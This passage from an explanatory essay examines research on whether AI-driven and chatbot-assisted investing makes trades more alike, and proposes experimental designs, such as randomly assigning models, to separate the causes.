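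Returns are also an imperfect guide to trades. Two funds that hold the same shares have similar returns even in a month when neither trades. And if the stock market accounts for an eighth of the variation in each ordinary hedge fund's returns, two such funds with otherwise unrelated strategies will still have a correlation of about 0.125. The 2025 version found that AI was especially common among funds that use systematic strategies across many kinds of asset, whose returns may depend less on the stock market. The lower correlation could therefore reflect what AI funds invest in more than how independently their models choose trades.

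Both versions found that AI hedge funds' advantage over other hedge funds declined over time, and the 2025 version linked the decline to the growth of AI-driven investing. Ren and colleagues describe a similar result for language models, whose readings of headlines predicted the next day's returns less well as more people used such models. One would expect this if many traders acted on the same signal, because their trades would move the price before the next day. However, better competitors using different methods could have the same effect.

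### Investors who consult chatbots

Chatbots may be making private investors trade more like professionals. Research by Xiumin Martin and colleagues, as described by WashU Olin, found that private investors' trading has resembled that of sophisticated institutions more closely since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially around companies' earnings calls. If both groups interpret an earnings call the same way, private investors are less likely to be buying when institutions sell. However, the research compares trading before and after the release, and much else changed over that time. The outage studies described earlier provide better evidence that ChatGPT itself affects trading, though they cannot show which investors were using it.

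Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, used data from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data identify the assistant's users and link their questions and the answers they received to their later trades. Gupta (2026) explains in *Your Portfolio on AI* that the data cover all the accounts each investor had connected to the platform, including those at other institutions. Because people began using the assistant at different times, Baldinger could compare new users with people who had not yet started.

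Using the assistant raised investment in index funds by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual shares. An index fund holds a small piece of every company in an index, so this made portfolios more diversified and probably more alike. If one investor owns only shares in a clothing retailer and another owns only shares in a bank, their portfolios share no holdings until both investors move money into the same index fund.

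Similar holdings need not lead to synchronised trades. People who buy and hold an index fund may trade less often than people who pick shares, and a fall in the retailer's shares gives them little reason to sell. But if they sell during a general panic, they sell every company in the index at once. Baldinger's main results are average changes in investment and diversification, which do not show whether users traded on the same days. Users also chose when to start using the assistant, and some may have started because they already planned to reorganise their savings.

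Language models can give very different advice when people ask them directly for shares to buy. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily recommendations from several models. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies whose prices had recently risen, and chose shares mainly by how much media attention the companies received. Media attention is the same for everyone and can change overnight, so investors who followed this advice could easily buy the same share on the same day. These findings differ from Baldinger's, which is a reason not to treat recommendations as trades. The people in Baldinger's study asked about their own finances and could ignore the answers.

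Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, argues that investors who rely on similar models will make the same mistakes at the same time, creating opportunities for professionals who think independently. This is plausible, and those professionals would limit the damage by trading against the crowd, but it is still a prediction about how chatbot users will behave.

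### Why similar trades do not reveal their cause

The trades of two funds could have a correlation of 0.3 for different reasons. The only thing the funds share might be public news that explains 30% of the variation in each fund's trades. They might instead receive different news but use the same model, whose quirks explain 30% of the variation. A common volatility rule could also produce the same correlation. Switching one fund to another model would reduce the correlation only in the second case.

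Ordinary account records contain the asset, time, price and size of a trade, but seldom the model behind it. European Union rules require investment firms to report a code for any algorithm that made the investment decision or carried out the order. But each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms that rent the same language model will report different ones. As Ren and colleagues point out, a provider can also update a model without the firm changing anything, so even a firm's own records may list a version that is no longer running.

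Some researchers infer AI use from trades. Sheng's *Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates how much a hedge fund relies on generative AI by measuring how much AI-generated information helps explain changes in the fund's portfolio, after allowing for other variables. This measure rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3–5% a year higher than those that did not.

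The measure is useful for studying performance but would be misleading as a test of synchronisation. It classifies funds as AI users when their trades follow AI-generated information. If that information supports the same trades for all of them, high-scoring funds will tend to trade alike because of how the score is defined. A fund whose analysts reached the same conclusions without AI could also score highly.

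Even a complete list of which firm uses which model would not show whether sharing a model caused firms to trade alike, because firms choose their models. Small funds might prefer the cheapest model and also have similar clients, data suppliers and risk rules. Any of these could make their trades alike.

### Designs that could separate the causes

Random assignment would deal with this problem. A platform could randomly give each consenting client one of two language models and, separately, one of two equally suitable risk rules, and then compare four kinds of client pairs. The table uses invented correlations to show the method.

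| Pair of clients | Correlation between trades |
|---|---|
| Same model and same rule | 0.35 |
| Same model, different rules | 0.25 |
| Different models, same rule | 0.22 |
| Different models and different rules | 0.12 |

Sharing a model adds 0.13 to the correlation, whichever rules the clients have, and sharing a rule adds 0.10. The remaining 0.12 comes from what all clients share, such as public news, the platform's data feed and the prices they see. A platform could break down the 0.12 by also assigning different data suppliers at random. In real data the effects might not simply add together, since a shared model could matter more when the risk rules are also the same.

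Model updates allow an easier test if they reach customers on different dates. Suppose trades by every pair of a provider's customers have a correlation of 0.30, and the provider then moves a random half of the customers to a new version. If pairs with the same version stay at 0.30 while mixed pairs fall to 0.22, the difference of 0.08 is due to the version. A market-wide news story during the test should not distort the comparison much, because it reaches all the customers. The test fails if every customer has to switch on the same day. It is less reliable if firms choose their own dates, because cautious firms may postpone an update while markets are turbulent.

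If a firm has saved everything its agent saw before a sale, researchers could also replay the decision by giving the same material to another model, or by removing one headline and running the original model again. They would have to repeat each test many times, because the large models in one study reviewed by Ren and colleagues were only 50% to 96% repeatable on identical inputs. Replays can separate the model's influence from that of its inputs, but only for recommendations. They cannot show how the market would have responded to a different trade.

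Prices complicate the live experiments too. If clients with one model sell enough to lower the price, clients with the other model may react to the fall, and the two groups' trading will look more alike than their models are. Researchers can limit this by running the trial on a small share of the trading in large, busy markets. But they would learn little from a small trial in calm conditions about a crash, when attention, risk rules and falling prices all push agents in the same direction. The trial would need to run long enough to include some turbulent days.

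A large broker could start collecting this evidence now. Robinhood's customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models for the company's own trading agents, so the broker can link at least some accounts to a model provider. It could start by comparing the trades of customers who chose different providers, although these customers may also prefer different shares. Robinhood could avoid this problem by randomly assigning a default model to new customers who have no preference.
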